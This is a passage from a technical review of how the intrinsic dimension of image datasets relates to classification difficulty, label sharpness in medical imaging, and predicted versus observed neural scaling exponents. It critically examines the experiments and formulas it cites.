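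The nearest-neighbour bound accounts for only a small part of the gap in error between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Konz and Mazurowski extend the bound to several classes by dividing n by the number of classes, which makes n ten times smaller for CIFAR-100. At d = 23, this raises n^(-1/d) by only 11%, but the error on CIFAR-100 is ten times the error on CIFAR-10. Most of the difference must therefore come from something other than d and n, such as how close the classes are to each other.

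The record accuracies also come from different networks, some of them pretrained on large collections of other images, so the table doesn't compare datasets at the same number of training images.

### Pairs of classes

Pope and colleagues removed several of these differences in a second comparison by giving every task two classes, the same D and the same network. They drew five random pairs of classes from each of MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and resized every image to 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels. They then trained ResNet-18 to tell the classes in each pair apart, using increasing numbers of images.

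At k = 5, the average estimate of d was about 11 for the MNIST pairs, 13 for SVHN, 18 for CIFAR-10 and 22 for ImageNet. The test errors broadly followed the same order, but some curves crossed when there were few training images. The gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 was smaller than the researchers had expected from the estimated dimensions. Pope and colleagues conclude that intrinsic dimension matters for real data but is not the only property that affects sample complexity.

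This is better evidence than the record accuracies, but it covers only four datasets. A random ranking by difficulty would match the ranking by d with probability 1 in 24. Many other properties would rank these datasets in the same order, from digits on a plain background to objects in cluttered scenes. Shrinking ImageNet's photographs to 32 by 32 pixels also removes detail that may help to identify the objects, which could make the ImageNet pairs harder for a reason unrelated to d.

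### Classes within one dataset

Comparing classes within a dataset avoids some of these problems, because the images share a format and the same network learns them all. Brown and colleagues argue that different classes lie on separate manifolds with different dimensions, and they estimated the intrinsic dimension of each of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. They chose this dataset because MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 are too easy for networks, and because their estimates for ImageNet classes were less reliable. They trained three networks and measured each one's test accuracy on every class.

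Accuracy tended to be lower for classes with a higher d. The correlation was −0.24 for VGG-19, −0.27 for ResNet-18 and −0.27 for ResNet-34, with average p-values between 0.006 and 0.019. The link is therefore probably real, but d accounts for only about 6% to 7.5% of the variance in accuracy between classes.

The true link may be somewhat stronger than the measured one, because random errors in either accuracy or d weaken a correlation. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, so the measured accuracy of a class that a network gets right 60% of the time has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The estimates of d, from 500 images or fewer, are also noisy.

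A class's dimension also doesn't measure how closely the class resembles other classes. A network may confuse maples with oaks even if pictures of maples vary in few ways. *Unveiling and Mitigating Generalized Biases of DNNs through the Intrinsic Dimensions* (Ma, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar negative correlation using the dimension of a network's activations, but that dimension depends on how well the network has learned the class.

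Brown and colleagues also tried to use d to improve a classifier. They weighted the training loss on each class by the class's estimated d divided by the average d over all classes, so a class with a d 25% above average received a weight of 1.25. Over five runs of ResNet-18, the average test accuracy rose from 61.38% ± 0.17 to 61.77% ± 0.20.

They call the gain marginal but significant because the error bars do not overlap, though the bars are only 0.02 points apart. If the margins are standard errors, as they are elsewhere in the paper, the gain is about 1.5 times its own standard error, which could easily happen by chance. The experiment also had no control that assigned the same weights to the wrong classes.

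Eser, Akbaş and colleagues (2025) included such a control in *Intrinsic Dimensionality as a Model-Free Measure of Class Imbalance*. They studied long-tailed datasets, in which some classes have far more images than others. In one version of CIFAR-10, the largest class has 100 times as many training images as the smallest. The table gives the test accuracy of ResNet-32 on this dataset and on a similar version of CIFAR-100.

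| Weights on the loss | Long-tailed CIFAR-10 | Long-tailed CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 38.9% |
| Higher for rarer classes | 74.7% | 41.1% |
| Proportional to d | 76.4% | 41.7% |
| Proportional to d, shuffled between classes | 71.5% | 38.8% |
| Proportional to d, in reverse order | 71.6% | 39.3% |

The gain disappeared when the weights were assigned to the wrong classes, so the estimates contain some information about which classes need more attention. But rarity is a major reason why classes are hard in these datasets, so weights based on d would also help if the rare classes happened to have higher estimates. With ten classes, this could easily occur by chance.

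A dataset with equal numbers of images per class avoids this problem. Eser and colleagues used one that combines the ten classes of CIFAR-10 with the ten of SVHN. The estimates of d were much higher for the CIFAR-10 classes than for the SVHN classes. With 100 images per class, a training method that showed the network high-dimensional classes more often reached 67.3% accuracy, against 66.4% for ordinary training. The margins of error were 0.8 and 1.4 points, so this gain could be due to chance.

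The benefit also depended on the estimator. On a long-tailed version of ImageNet, an existing method reached 56.1%. Adding weights from the maximum-likelihood estimator (MLE) lowered this to 54.4%, while adding weights from FisherS, the estimator that Eser and colleagues prefer, raised it to 56.5%.

FisherS infers the dimension from how easily flat boundaries separate each point from the others. It first discards every principal component whose variance is less than a tenth of the largest. This step probably explains why its estimates for CIFAR-10 hardly changed when Eser and colleagues added enough noise to make the pictures almost unrecognisable. The noise raised the true dimension to 3,072, the number of pixel values, so FisherS measures the broad variation between images rather than d in the strict sense.

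Eser and colleagues justify the weights with a theorem stating that a class needs at least about (1/ε)^d training examples to reach error ε. If this were right, a class with d = 20 would need ten billion times as many examples as one with d = 10 to reach an error of 10%, but their weights would differ only by a factor of two. The proof sketch also relies on bounds that give a sufficient number of examples, which doesn't show that this many are necessary.

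### Medical images

The clearest evidence that datasets with a low d can be hard comes from medical imaging. Konz, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *The Intrinsic Manifolds of Radiological Images and their Role in Deep Learning*, studied seven radiology datasets, each with a yes-or-no task. The tasks were to detect:

- fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays (CheXpert)
- osteoarthritis in knee X-rays (OAI)
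- abnormalities in X-rays of bones and joints (MURA)
- cancer in breast MRI scans
- tumours in brain MRI scans
- a raised risk of cancer in prostate MRI scans
- bleeding in CT scans of the head.

"The Intrinsic Manifolds of Radiological Images and their Role in Deep Learning" estimates the intrinsic dimension d by maximum likelihood, using k = 20 nearest neighbours and 7,500 images from each dataset. It finds that radiology datasets generally have a lower d than natural image datasets. When ResNet-18 was trained on 2,000 images from each dataset and tested on 750 others, its accuracy fell roughly linearly as d rose, by 1.9 percentage points per dimension for radiology datasets and 0.75 points for natural image datasets. The radiology slope was almost the same across nine networks.

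The estimated d was 13 for OAI, 14 for MURA and 20 for CheXpert, against 43 for ImageNet. A lower d would be expected to make a task easier, but all three radiology tasks were harder than telling apart two ImageNet classes. Konz and colleagues conclude that the features of radiological images are individually harder to learn.

The gap between the two slopes may come partly from how Konz and colleagues measured d. For natural images, they used Pope and colleagues' published estimates for whole datasets, which range from 13 for MNIST to 43 for ImageNet. But each network had to learn only two classes, and Pope and colleagues' estimates for pairs of classes range only from about 11 to 22. Spreading the same fall in accuracy over 11 dimensions instead of 30 gives a slope of about 2 points per dimension, close to the radiology figure. This calculation is rough because the estimates for pairs used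 smaller images and a smaller k.

Konz and Mazurowski avoided this mismatch in 2024 by estimating d from the training images themselves. They used the same seven radiology datasets and pairs of classes from ImageNet, CIFAR-10, SVHN and MNIST. They trained three ResNets and three VGG networks on 500 to 1,750 images until the networks fitted every training image, then tested them on 750 other images. For natural images, they averaged the results over five random pairs of classes.

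Test loss generally rose with d within each group. But at a similar d and the same n, networks trained on medical images tended to do much worse, and their loss rose much faster with d. The difference between the groups therefore doesn't come only from the mismatched estimates in the earlier study.

The medical datasets also test the effect of ambient dimension. Konz and Mazurowski trained ResNet-18 on versions of each dataset from 32 to 512 pixels a side, a 256-fold increase in D, and accuracy dropped little at the lowest resolutions. This is more informative than Pope and colleagues' enlarged pictures, because shrinking a real scan removes detail. The result applies to classifying whole images, and Konz and Mazurowski expect tasks such as outlining an organ to need the finer detail.

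### Label sharpness

Konz and Mazurowski suggest that medical images are harder because two scans can look almost the same and still have different labels. A small tumour changes the label of a breast scan, for instance, but alters only a few pixels. Their measure of this, *label sharpness*, estimates the Lipschitz constant K_F of the true labelling function, which appears in the nearest-neighbour bound:

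K̂_F = max over all pairs (i, j) of |y_i − y_j| / ‖x_i − x_j‖.

Here x_i and x_j are two images, y_i and y_j are their labels (0 or 1), and the denominator is the distance between the images.

Suppose a healthy scan has four pixels, each with a brightness of 0.2, and a second scan is identical except that a tumour raises one pixel to 0.7. The distance between the scans is 0.5 and their labels differ by 1, so the ratio of label difference to distance is 2. If the disease had raised all four pixels by 0.5, the distance would be 1 and the ratio would be 1. Two scans with the same label have a ratio of 0, however similar they are. The label sharpness of a dataset is the largest ratio between any two of its images, which is 1 divided by the smallest distance between two images with different labels.

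Konz and Mazurowski calculate label sharpness from 1,000 images, half from each class. For natural images, they average it over 25 random pairs of classes. The typical value is about 2.5 × 10^-4 for the medical datasets and 1 × 10^-4 for the natural ones.

These values don't match the stated scale of the images. They imply smallest distances of about 4,000 and 10,000, but two colour images of 224 by 224 pixels can be at most 388 apart if pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the paper states. The values would make sense if the pixels ran from 0 to 255. The mismatch doesn't affect the comparison between datasets if they all used the same scale.

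Part of the gap may come from how the images are stored. A greyscale scan has one value per pixel, while a colour photograph has three. Copying the grey value into three channels multiplies every distance by √3, which would lower a sharpness of 2.5 to about 1.4. Konz and Mazurowski use the original number of channels in their main figures, but report similar results with three channels throughout.

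Label sharpness also depends on a single pair of images, so one wrong label or near-duplicate could determine the value. In the breast and brain datasets, the healthy images are slices at least five positions away from any slice showing a tumour. The closest pair with different labels may therefore come from the same patient, and the sharpness would then partly reflect how the researchers assembled the dataset.

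### From an upper bound to a prediction

To connect sharpness to test loss, Konz and Mazurowski start from the bound of order K_F × n^(-1/d). Taking logarithms gives

log(test loss) ≲ −(1/d) × log n + log K_F + a,

where a is a constant. With 1,750 training images, raising d from 10 to 20 increases n^(-1/d) from 0.47 to 0.69, or by a factor of about 1.5. A sharpness 2.5 times as high raises the bound by a factor of 2.5, so over this range it matters more than doubling the dimension.

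On a logarithmic scale, though, K_F only moves the curve up by a constant amount. It could explain why the loss is higher for medical images at every d, but not why the logarithm of the loss rises more steeply with d.

A more basic problem with using the formula as a prediction is that it is an upper bound, and a dataset with a higher bound can still have a lower loss. One of Konz and Mazurowski's own experiments shows how far the losses can differ from the formula. They trained all six networks on CheXpert and on two classes of CIFAR-10, which have a similar d of about 15 to 17, using 1,000 and then 9,250 images. The table gives the test losses.

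| Network | CIFAR-10, n = 1,000 | CheXpert, n = 1,000 | CIFAR-10, n = 9,250 | CheXpert, n = 9,250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.68 |
| VGG-13 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| VGG-16 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| VGG-19 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

If the formula were an equality, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 9,250 images would lower every loss by about 13%. The CheXpert losses fell by 10% to 43%, and the CIFAR-10 losses fell by 69% to 89%. The ratio between the two datasets' losses would also stay the same, but the CheXpert loss was 0.7 to 2.5 times the CIFAR-10 loss with 1,000 images and 3.5 to 7.3 times with 9,250.

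The medical task was clearly harder at the larger size, even though d was similar. A network that gave every image a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and most of the CheXpert networks did only slightly better than that with 9,250 images.

Konz and Mazurowski tested statistically whether the formula should include sharpness. They treated it as an equality and fitted it to their results with and without the sharpness term, log K_F, adjusting only the constant. The version with sharpness fitted better for each of the six networks, with log-likelihood ratios between 7.6 and 13.5.

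This shows that the extra term improves the fit, but not that sharpness is the reason. The 66 results for each network come from only 11 datasets, so they are not independent. Medical datasets have higher losses and higher sharpness, so any other quantity that is higher for medical images would also improve the fit. Even a variable recording only whether the images are medical might do as well.

Konz and Mazurowski's experiments on adversarial attacks give a reason to take this possibility seriously. These attacks change an image very slightly so that a network misclassifies it. They argue that networks trained on data with sharper labels should be easier to fool, and tested this by shifting each pixel by up to 2/255 of its range. Across all 11 datasets, the damage from the attacks correlated with sharpness at 0.37 to 0.70, depending on the network. Among the four natural datasets alone,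 the correlation was negative for every network, at −0.36 to −0.42. The positive correlation across all 11 may therefore mostly reflect differences between medical and natural images.

Konz and Mazurowski acknowledge that they cannot say definitively whether sharpness causes the difference in test loss, and that other factors may contribute. They also tested a dataset of skin photographs with a d of about 12 and a sharpness of about 1 × 10^-4, which is at the upper end of the range for natural datasets. As they had predicted, the test losses fell between those typical of the natural and medical datasets, but this is only one more dataset.

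### Different labels for the same kind of image

Changing the labels while keeping the same kind of image tests more directly whether the task matters separately from d. In 2022, Konz and colleagues changed the task for three of their seven radiology datasets. On CheXpert, for example, the networks had to detect fluid in the lungs instead of fluid around them. With ResNet-18, accuracy across the seven datasets then fell by 1.2 points per dimension instead of 2.0, so the slope depends on the task.

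Konz and Mazurowski made a similar comparison with head CT scans. One task was to detect any bleeding, and the other was to detect epidural bleeding, which occurs between the skull and the brain's outer covering. They treated n and d as the same for both tasks. Label sharpness was 2.1 × 10^-4 for any bleeding and 1.45 × 10^-4 for epidural bleeding, so they predicted that epidural bleeding would be easier to detect.

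All six networks were more accurate on the second task, by 4 to 12 percentage points. The paper also states that all six had a lower test loss, but its figures show a higher loss for VGG-16 (0.62 against 0.50) and VGG-19 (0.90 against 0.51). The prediction therefore held for accuracy and for four of the six losses.

An estimate of d doesn't use labels, so it can't distinguish between two tasks on the same images. *3L-D*, the later dataset of photographs at six light levels, treats a low estimated dimension as a sign that its images are learnable, but whether a network can learn from them also depends on what it has to predict.

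## Predicting scaling exponents from intrinsic dimension

Comparisons between datasets show only whether error tends to rise with d. A stricter test is to use d to predict the *scaling exponent*. A network's test loss often falls in proportion to a power of the number of parameters P or training examples n, and the scaling exponent is the size of that power. If the loss falls as P^(-0.2), the exponent is 0.2, and halving the loss takes 32 times as many parameters. If intrinsic dimension determines how fast networks improve, it should be possible to calculate the exponent in advance by measuring d.

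### From cells to an exponent

In *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, Sharma and Kaplan (2020) derived a formula for predicting the scaling exponent from intrinsic dimension when training data is unlimited. Suppose the target is a smooth function on a d-dimensional unit cube, and the network divides the cube into h^(-d) cells of side h. If the network has P parameters, one for each cell, then P = h^(-d), so h = P^(-1/d).

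A network that outputs a constant in each cell has an error of about h, so its squared loss falls as h², or P^(-2/d). A ReLU network can do better because its output is piecewise linear. A linear function with the right value and slope differs from a smooth target only because the target curves, so its error is about h² and its squared loss is about h⁴, or P^(-4/d). A linear fit needs d + 1 numbers per cell instead of one, but that changes only the constant factor. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, gives the same exponent because it grows with the square of the error near the correct probabilities.

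The predicted exponent is therefore 4/d. For ImageNet, this is 0.15 at d = 26 and 0.09 at d = 43, so halving the loss would take about 90 or 1,700 times as many parameters, respectively.

Sharma and Kaplan expect 4/d to be exact only for a target with no special structure. A simpler target allows faster learning, so in general 4/d is a lower limit on the exponent. An exponent well below 4/d would contradict the theory, but an exponent above it might only mean that the target is simple.

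### Teacher and student networks

Sharma and Kaplan first tested the formula on artificial data. The target function was a network with random, fixed weights, called the teacher. They varied between 2 and 19 of its 20 inputs and trained student networks of many sizes to copy its output, using an unlimited supply of fresh inputs. They then measured d by applying TwoNN to 12,000 activation vectors from each student's last hidden layer. The table gives some of the results for cross-entropy loss, with each d converted to the exponent 4/d.

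| Varying inputs | Measured d | Exponent predicted from inputs | Exponent predicted from measured d | Observed exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 2.00 | 2.12 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 3.9 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 9 | 8.1 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 13 | 11.1 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| 19 | 13.7 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.30 |

Across all the teachers, the best-fitting exponent was 4.08 divided by the measured d, almost exactly as predicted. The one large discrepancy, for teachers with two inputs, disappeared when the loss was squared error.

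The formula is less accurate if d is the number of varying inputs, which the experimenters knew exactly. With 19 inputs it predicts that halving the loss takes 27 times as many parameters, but the students needed only 10 times as many. Sharma and Kaplan suggest that random teachers depend on some inputs only weakly. When they generated 5,000 teachers with up to nine inputs and kept the least linear, the number of inputs predicted the exponent more accurately.

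The inputs filled a cube, so the estimator's bias may also have helped the theory. With 17 varying inputs the measured d was 13.3, close to the 14.2 that TwoNN gave for a 17-dimensional cube in Huang and colleagues' tests. Sharma and Kaplan acknowledge that errors in measuring d could work in the theory's favour. They suggest this is because the estimate is too low where data are sparse, and a network's errors also matter less there.

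Bahri and colleagues avoided this problem by using the number of inputs as d. They varied the number of training examples instead of the size of the student, and found exponents close to 4/d for 2 to 9 inputs. This is good evidence for the formula at low d.

Sharma and Kaplan tested the reasoning behind the formula in two further experiments. In the first, the loss was the error raised to the power p instead of squared. The exponent should then be 2p/d, and this held for a target with d of about 7. In the second, they summed three teachers that each depended on its own three inputs. The sum had a measured d of 7.3, which gives an exponent of 0.55, but the observed exponent was 1.5. A student can learn each part separately, so the part with the highest dimension sets the exponent. If the labels of photographs break down in a similar way, the total d could make them seem much harder to learn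 than they are.

### Image classifiers and language models

The journal version, *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2022), gives measured values for four image datasets and for text. For the images, Sharma and Kaplan trained small convolutional networks of increasing width. For text, they used a published exponent and measured d in the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI.

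| Data | Measured d | Predicted exponent, 4/d | Observed exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 17.0 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| SVHN | 11.4 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 9.9 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| MNIST | 9.4 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Text | over 90 | below 0.04 | 0.076 |

The prediction is close for three of the image datasets. For MNIST, the formula predicts that halving the loss takes five times as many parameters, but the networks needed less than three times as many.

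The image results cover only a narrow range of network sizes. The largest CIFAR-10 network had about 70,000 parameters, 13 times as many as the smallest, and larger networks began to overfit. Sharma and Kaplan say the power laws are less clear on the other three datasets than on CIFAR-10. Even on CIFAR-10, the exponent was 0.28 for the training loss and 0.22 for the test loss, although the theory assumes enough data to make the two equal.

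A larger problem is that d here is the dimension of the network's activations, not of the images, and estimates from pixels fit worse. For CIFAR-10, the maximum-likelihood estimates without the second bias correction are 26 to 28, which gives an exponent of about 0.15 instead of 0.22. For MNIST they are 14 to 15, which gives less than half the observed exponent.

Sharma and Kaplan argue that the relevant manifold depends on the task as well as the data, because a classifier can ignore features that don't affect the label. They also quote measurements from more powerful networks on CIFAR-10, where the activation dimension is about 8 and the exponent is about 0.5, again in agreement with 4/d. But if the same photographs have a dimension of 17 in one network and 8 in another, the formula doesn't predict the exponent from the photographs alone.

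For text, the observed exponent is nearly twice the prediction. Sharma and Kaplan point out that the theory allows this, since 4/d is only a lower limit, but they don't know the cause of the gap. They measured a d of well over 90 when each activation they compared came from a different text, but about 7 when all of them came from a single passage.

### When the exponent does not depend on dimension

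The formula applies only if the resource being increased, whether parameters or training examples, is the one that limits the network. Bahri and colleagues call this *resolution-limited* scaling, one of two cases they distinguish. The other resource is so plentiful that it has no effect, so increasing the limiting one lets the network divide the manifold more finely, and the exponent depends on d.

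In *variance-limited* scaling, the resource held fixed is the one that limits performance. As a small network is trained on more data, its loss approaches the lowest that a network of its size can reach. The loss above this limit comes from random variation in the choice of training examples and shrinks as 1/n, as the variance of an average does, so its exponent is 1 whatever the data. The same argument gives an exponent of 1 for the width of a network trained on a small, fixed dataset.

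Bahri and colleagues confirmed this with networks of about 1,000 parameters trained on much larger datasets, and with very wide networks trained on only 100 examples. The exponent was close to 1 across different images, network types and losses. Under the formula 4/d, this would mean that every dataset has an intrinsic dimension of about four.

*Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) applies this distinction to models trained on molecules. The exponent for model size was about 1, which the paper interprets as variance-limited. The exponent for data was about 0.54, which it interprets as resolution-limited, and 4/0.54 gives a dimension d of about 7. Because this calculation uses the formula to infer d, it does not test the formula.

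Bahri and colleagues also studied resolution-limited scaling on standard image datasets, where they describe the relationship between d and the exponent as less clear than in teacher-student experiments. Merging the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into fewer, broader ones changed the loss but not the exponent, while adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images changed the exponent strongly. They conclude that the exponent depends on the images, not the task.

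This agrees with the idea that the geometry of the images determines the exponent, but it is hard to reconcile with Sharma and Kaplan's view that the manifold depends on the task. Also, d in the strict sense can't explain the noise result, because the strength of the noise affected the exponent but doesn't change d. If dimension explains the result, it must be the dimension at some particular scale.

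### Learning curves of kernel methods

The learning curves of kernel methods are easier to analyse than those of neural networks. *Asymptotic learning curves of kernel methods* (Spigler, Geiger and Wyart, 2019) measured how the error of kernel methods falls with the training set size n when telling odd from even digits in MNIST, and one half of the CIFAR-10 classes from the other. The exponent was about 0.4 for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10, and was almost the same for two kernels and for regression and classification.

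If the target is only known to be Lipschitz, the guaranteed exponent is one over the dimension. With the ambient dimension D, this is 0.0013 for MNIST and 0.0003 for CIFAR-10, hundreds of times smaller than the observed values. Spigler and colleagues derived a more precise formula for random target functions. If the kernel is smooth enough, the exponent is about 2s/d for a target with s derivatives. With D in place of d, the observed exponents for both datasets would require targets with more than 150 derivatives, a number they consider unrealistic.

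They therefore measured an effective dimension d from the average distance between an image and its nearest neighbour, which should shrink as n^(-1/d) as the number of images n grows. By comparing the images with points on spheres of known dimension, they estimated d to be about 15 for MNIST and 35 for CIFAR-10. With these dimensions, the targets need only about three derivatives for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10.

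This strongly favours a low dimension over D, but it doesn't confirm the formula, because nobody has measured s independently. The dimension of CIFAR-10 is a little over twice that of MNIST, but its exponent is only a quarter as large, so d alone can't account for the difference. At such dimensions, the distance to the nearest neighbour also changes too slowly with n for anyone to reliably tell a dimension of 35 from one of 30 or 40.

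Spigler and colleagues predicted the exponents more accurately without using d. A kernel defines a list of patterns across the images, called eigenvectors, ordered by how much weight the kernel gives them. With n examples, a kernel method can learn roughly the first n patterns, and the remaining error is the part of the labels that depends on later patterns. Calculating this part from the images and labels gave predicted exponents of 0.36 for MNIST and 0.07 for CIFAR-10, close to the observed 0.4 and 0.1.

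Networks can improve much faster than kernels on the same images. On CIFAR-10, the exponent for powerful networks is 0.5, five times the kernel's. For the best networks on ImageNet, Spigler and colleagues quote exponents of 0.3 to 0.5 in n, whereas 4/d gives 0.09 to 0.15 with Pope and colleagues' estimates. At an exponent of 0.3, halving the error takes 10 times as much data, compared with the 90 to 1,700 times that 4/d implies. The prediction from pixels is still correct as a lower limit, but it is far below the actual rate.

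### Rival explanations of power laws

A power law alone is weak evidence for the manifold account, since other mechanisms also produce one. The review *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) identifies at least three distinct explanations of resolution-limited scaling and describes the causes as poorly understood.

One alternative starts from the eigenvalues of a kernel, the weights it gives to its patterns. Bahri and colleagues show that if the i-th eigenvalue falls as i^(-(1+a)), the loss of a linear model falls as n^(-a) with the number of training examples n and as P^(-a) with the number of parameters P. On a d-dimensional manifold, the number of wave patterns with frequency below w grows as w^d, so the i-th pattern has a frequency of about i^(1/d). A smooth kernel gives little weight to high frequencies. If it has t derivatives, its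 eigenvalues fall at least as fast as i^(-(1+t/d)). If they fall at exactly this rate, the exponent a is t/d.

In that case the spectrum is another way of describing the manifold account. But eigenvalues can also fall quickly because the data vary much more in some directions than in others, even if d is high. The derivation also assumes that the target depends about equally on all the patterns, which was true of Bahri and colleagues' artificial targets but not of real labels.

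The spectrum of the pixel values is a more serious alternative to intrinsic dimension. In *Does the Data Induce Capacity Control in Deep Learning?*, Yang, Mao and Chaudhari (2022) found that the eigenvalues of the input correlation matrix in typical image datasets drop sharply at first, then spread evenly over an exponentially large range. Networks generalised poorly on data without this pattern. The pattern is different from low intrinsic dimension. A white pixel moving along a row of 64 positions gives d = 1 but 63 equal eigenvalues, while photographs with slight noise have d = D and eigenvalues that fall steeply. The paper's explanation addresses why networks generalise at all, and doesn't by itself give a value for the exponent.

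*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) departs furthest from the manifold theory because it makes no use of geometry. It proposes that a network's knowledge consists of separate skills, which the network learns in order of how often they are useful. Suppose the frequency of the i-th skill is proportional to i^(-b), with b above 1. A network that has learned the first m skills still makes errors on the rest, whose total frequency is proportional to m^(-(b−1)). If the number of skills it can hold is proportional to P, the loss falls as P^(-(b−1)). Language models with an exponent of 0.076 would need b = 1.076.

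Michaud and colleagues confirmed the prediction on toy datasets. They then used the gradients of language models to group the models' predictions into skills, and found tentative evidence that the frequencies of these skills follow a power law consistent with the observed exponent. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that when AlphaZero plays Connect Four and Pentago against itself, the frequencies of board positions also follow a power law.

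The two accounts differ on how a network improves as it grows. In one, the network divides a manifold into smaller cells, so all its predictions get slightly better. In the other, it learns separate skills, and each prediction stays poor until the network learns the skill it needs. One could tell the accounts apart by changing how often each kind of image appears in a dataset without changing the images themselves, which would alter the frequencies of the skills but hardly change the intrinsic dimension d.

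Comparing the exponents for n and P does not distinguish the two accounts. In the skills model, a network must see about m^b examples before the m-th skill appears often enough to learn, so the exponent for n is (b − 1)/b, which equals a/(1 + a) if a is the exponent for P. The manifold account gives the same relation for a target with one derivative, where the exponents are 2/d for P and 2/(2 + d) for n. For models like GPT-2, both accounts use the observed exponent of 0.076 for P to predict 0.07 for n, which is lower than the measured 0.095.

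*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that published exponents for size and for training steps fit better with an alternative in which every skill takes the same number of steps to learn. It also notes that both versions predict no improvement when b = 1, contrary to observation. Accounts based on skills and accounts based on intrinsic dimension may each hold for different data. *Neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution* describes a mathematical model of datasets that produces power laws either from many separate subtasks of very different sizes or from a single dominant manifold.

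### Transformers and other recent tests

Theorems about low-dimensional data now cover transformers, the networks behind current language models. In *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, Havrilla and Liao (2024) prove that the best-fitting transformer in a suitable class has squared error of at most about n^(-2/(2+d)) for a Lipschitz target, and that the error from limited network size falls as P^(-2/d). *Transformers for Learning on Noisy and Task-Level Manifolds* extends such results to inputs that lie near a manifold instead of exactly on it.

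The transformer in the proof is very different from those used in practice. For d = 15 and a million examples, it needs on the order of three million attention heads, the components that combine information from different positions in the input. The models in Havrilla and Liao's experiments have 144 heads, 12 in each of 12 layers.

They trained models with 125 million parameters on web text, database code and simple stories, varying the amount of data a thousandfold. They estimated the intrinsic dimension d by maximum likelihood from the last layer's activations. The observed exponents lay between 0.10 and 0.15, and the predictions were within 0.02 of them. The stories had the lowest d and the highest exponent, as the theory requires. But the predictions are less precise than they sound, because guessing 0.125 for every dataset would have been wrong by at most 0.025.

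The predictions for model size were less accurate. For web text, Havrilla and Liao measured d at about 15.6, which gives an exponent of 0.13, compared with the published 0.076 for models like GPT-2. Their d is also far below the 90 or more that Sharma and Kaplan found in GPT-2. One possible reason is that they took 32 activations from each document, and activations from the same text lie close together. Their estimate also rose to 20.0 when they used a larger model on the same corpus. Each paper tests its own formula with its own d, so neither paper's results support the other's.

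The observed exponent is also uncertain, because it depends on how the fit treats the minimum possible loss. A language model's loss can't reach zero, since nobody can predict every next word. Fitting a power law to the whole loss gives an exponent of 0.076 for model size. For DeepMind's Chinchilla models, researchers first subtracted an estimated minimum and got 0.34. Under the formula 4/d, these exponents imply dimensions of 53 and 12. *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents* (2026) argues that the constant part of the loss is too large for the Chinchilla exponent to matter on big datasets, and that d sets a lower limit on the exponent.

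*The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) derives an exponent of 2/d instead of 4/d, which would halve both of those dimensions. According to the paper, such conversions give only the order of magnitude, because exponents also reflect how well the networks were trained.

Predicted and measured exponents agree best when the experimenters know the intrinsic dimension d. In *A Geometric Understanding of Denoising Autoencoder with Applications to Image Denoising*, networks that remove noise from points on simple shapes had exponents close to the predicted 2/(d+2), though the fits stop before the error levels off. But for the surfaces that Koulakis and Seibold fitted to drawn shapes, the error curves matched a theoretical rate that depends on more than dimension better than one that depends on dimension alone.

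One can also test the geometric step without a network. *Fast k-means Seeding Under The Manifold Hypothesis* (2026) divides datasets into clusters and measures how fast the squared distance to the nearest cluster centre falls as the number of clusters grows. On a d-dimensional manifold, this distance should fall as a power law with exponent 2/d. Power laws explained about 95% or more of the variation in the results. This supports the assumption that cells shrink at a steady rate, but doesn't test the further assumption that networks use their parameters to make such cells.

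The formula cannot be applied to some tasks because their data has no well-defined d. Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026), in *Symmetry without a manifold*, study sets of points that look the same from every member, like the hours on a clock face. Each hour has two nearest neighbours at the same distance, so the ratio of these distances, which TwoNN uses, is always 1 and the estimate is undefined. More generally, on such finite sets the estimate reflects the scale of measurement instead of a dimension. When there was enough data, the speed of learning depended mainly on weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. Varying the penalty changed their fitted constant by a factor of 47, while varying the size of the set changed it by a factor of only 1.10.

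## The dimension of activations inside trained networks

Sharma and Kaplan based their predictions for photographs on the dimension of a network's activations, which gave exponents closer to the observed ones than the dimension of the pixels did. The intrinsic dimension of the images can affect learning, but training doesn't change it. The dimension of the activations, however, depends on the network's weights, so it is partly a result of learning.

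A good classifier maps images of the same class to nearby activations and discards much of what distinguishes them. If it sent every photograph of a class to a single point, the activations for 1,000 classes would be 1,000 points, which have dimension 0 whatever the dimension of the photographs. A low representation dimension might still help the network generalise, or something else, such as a better architecture, might lower both the dimension and the test error.

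### The profile across layers

Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, made the first systematic measurements of how representation dimension changes with depth. They used 14 convolutional networks already trained on ImageNet: AlexNet, eight VGG networks and five ResNets. For each of the seven largest ImageNet classes, they took 500 images, recorded the activations at selected layers and estimated their dimension with TwoNN, then averaged the estimates over the classes.

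The dimension rose in the early layers, peaked and then fell towards the output, in a hunchback shape. In the VGG networks and ResNets, the peak was between 100 and 120 and came 20% to 40% of the way through the network. At the output, the dimension was often around ten. Even the peak is far smaller than the number of units, which is 802,816 in the first pooling layer of VGG-16.

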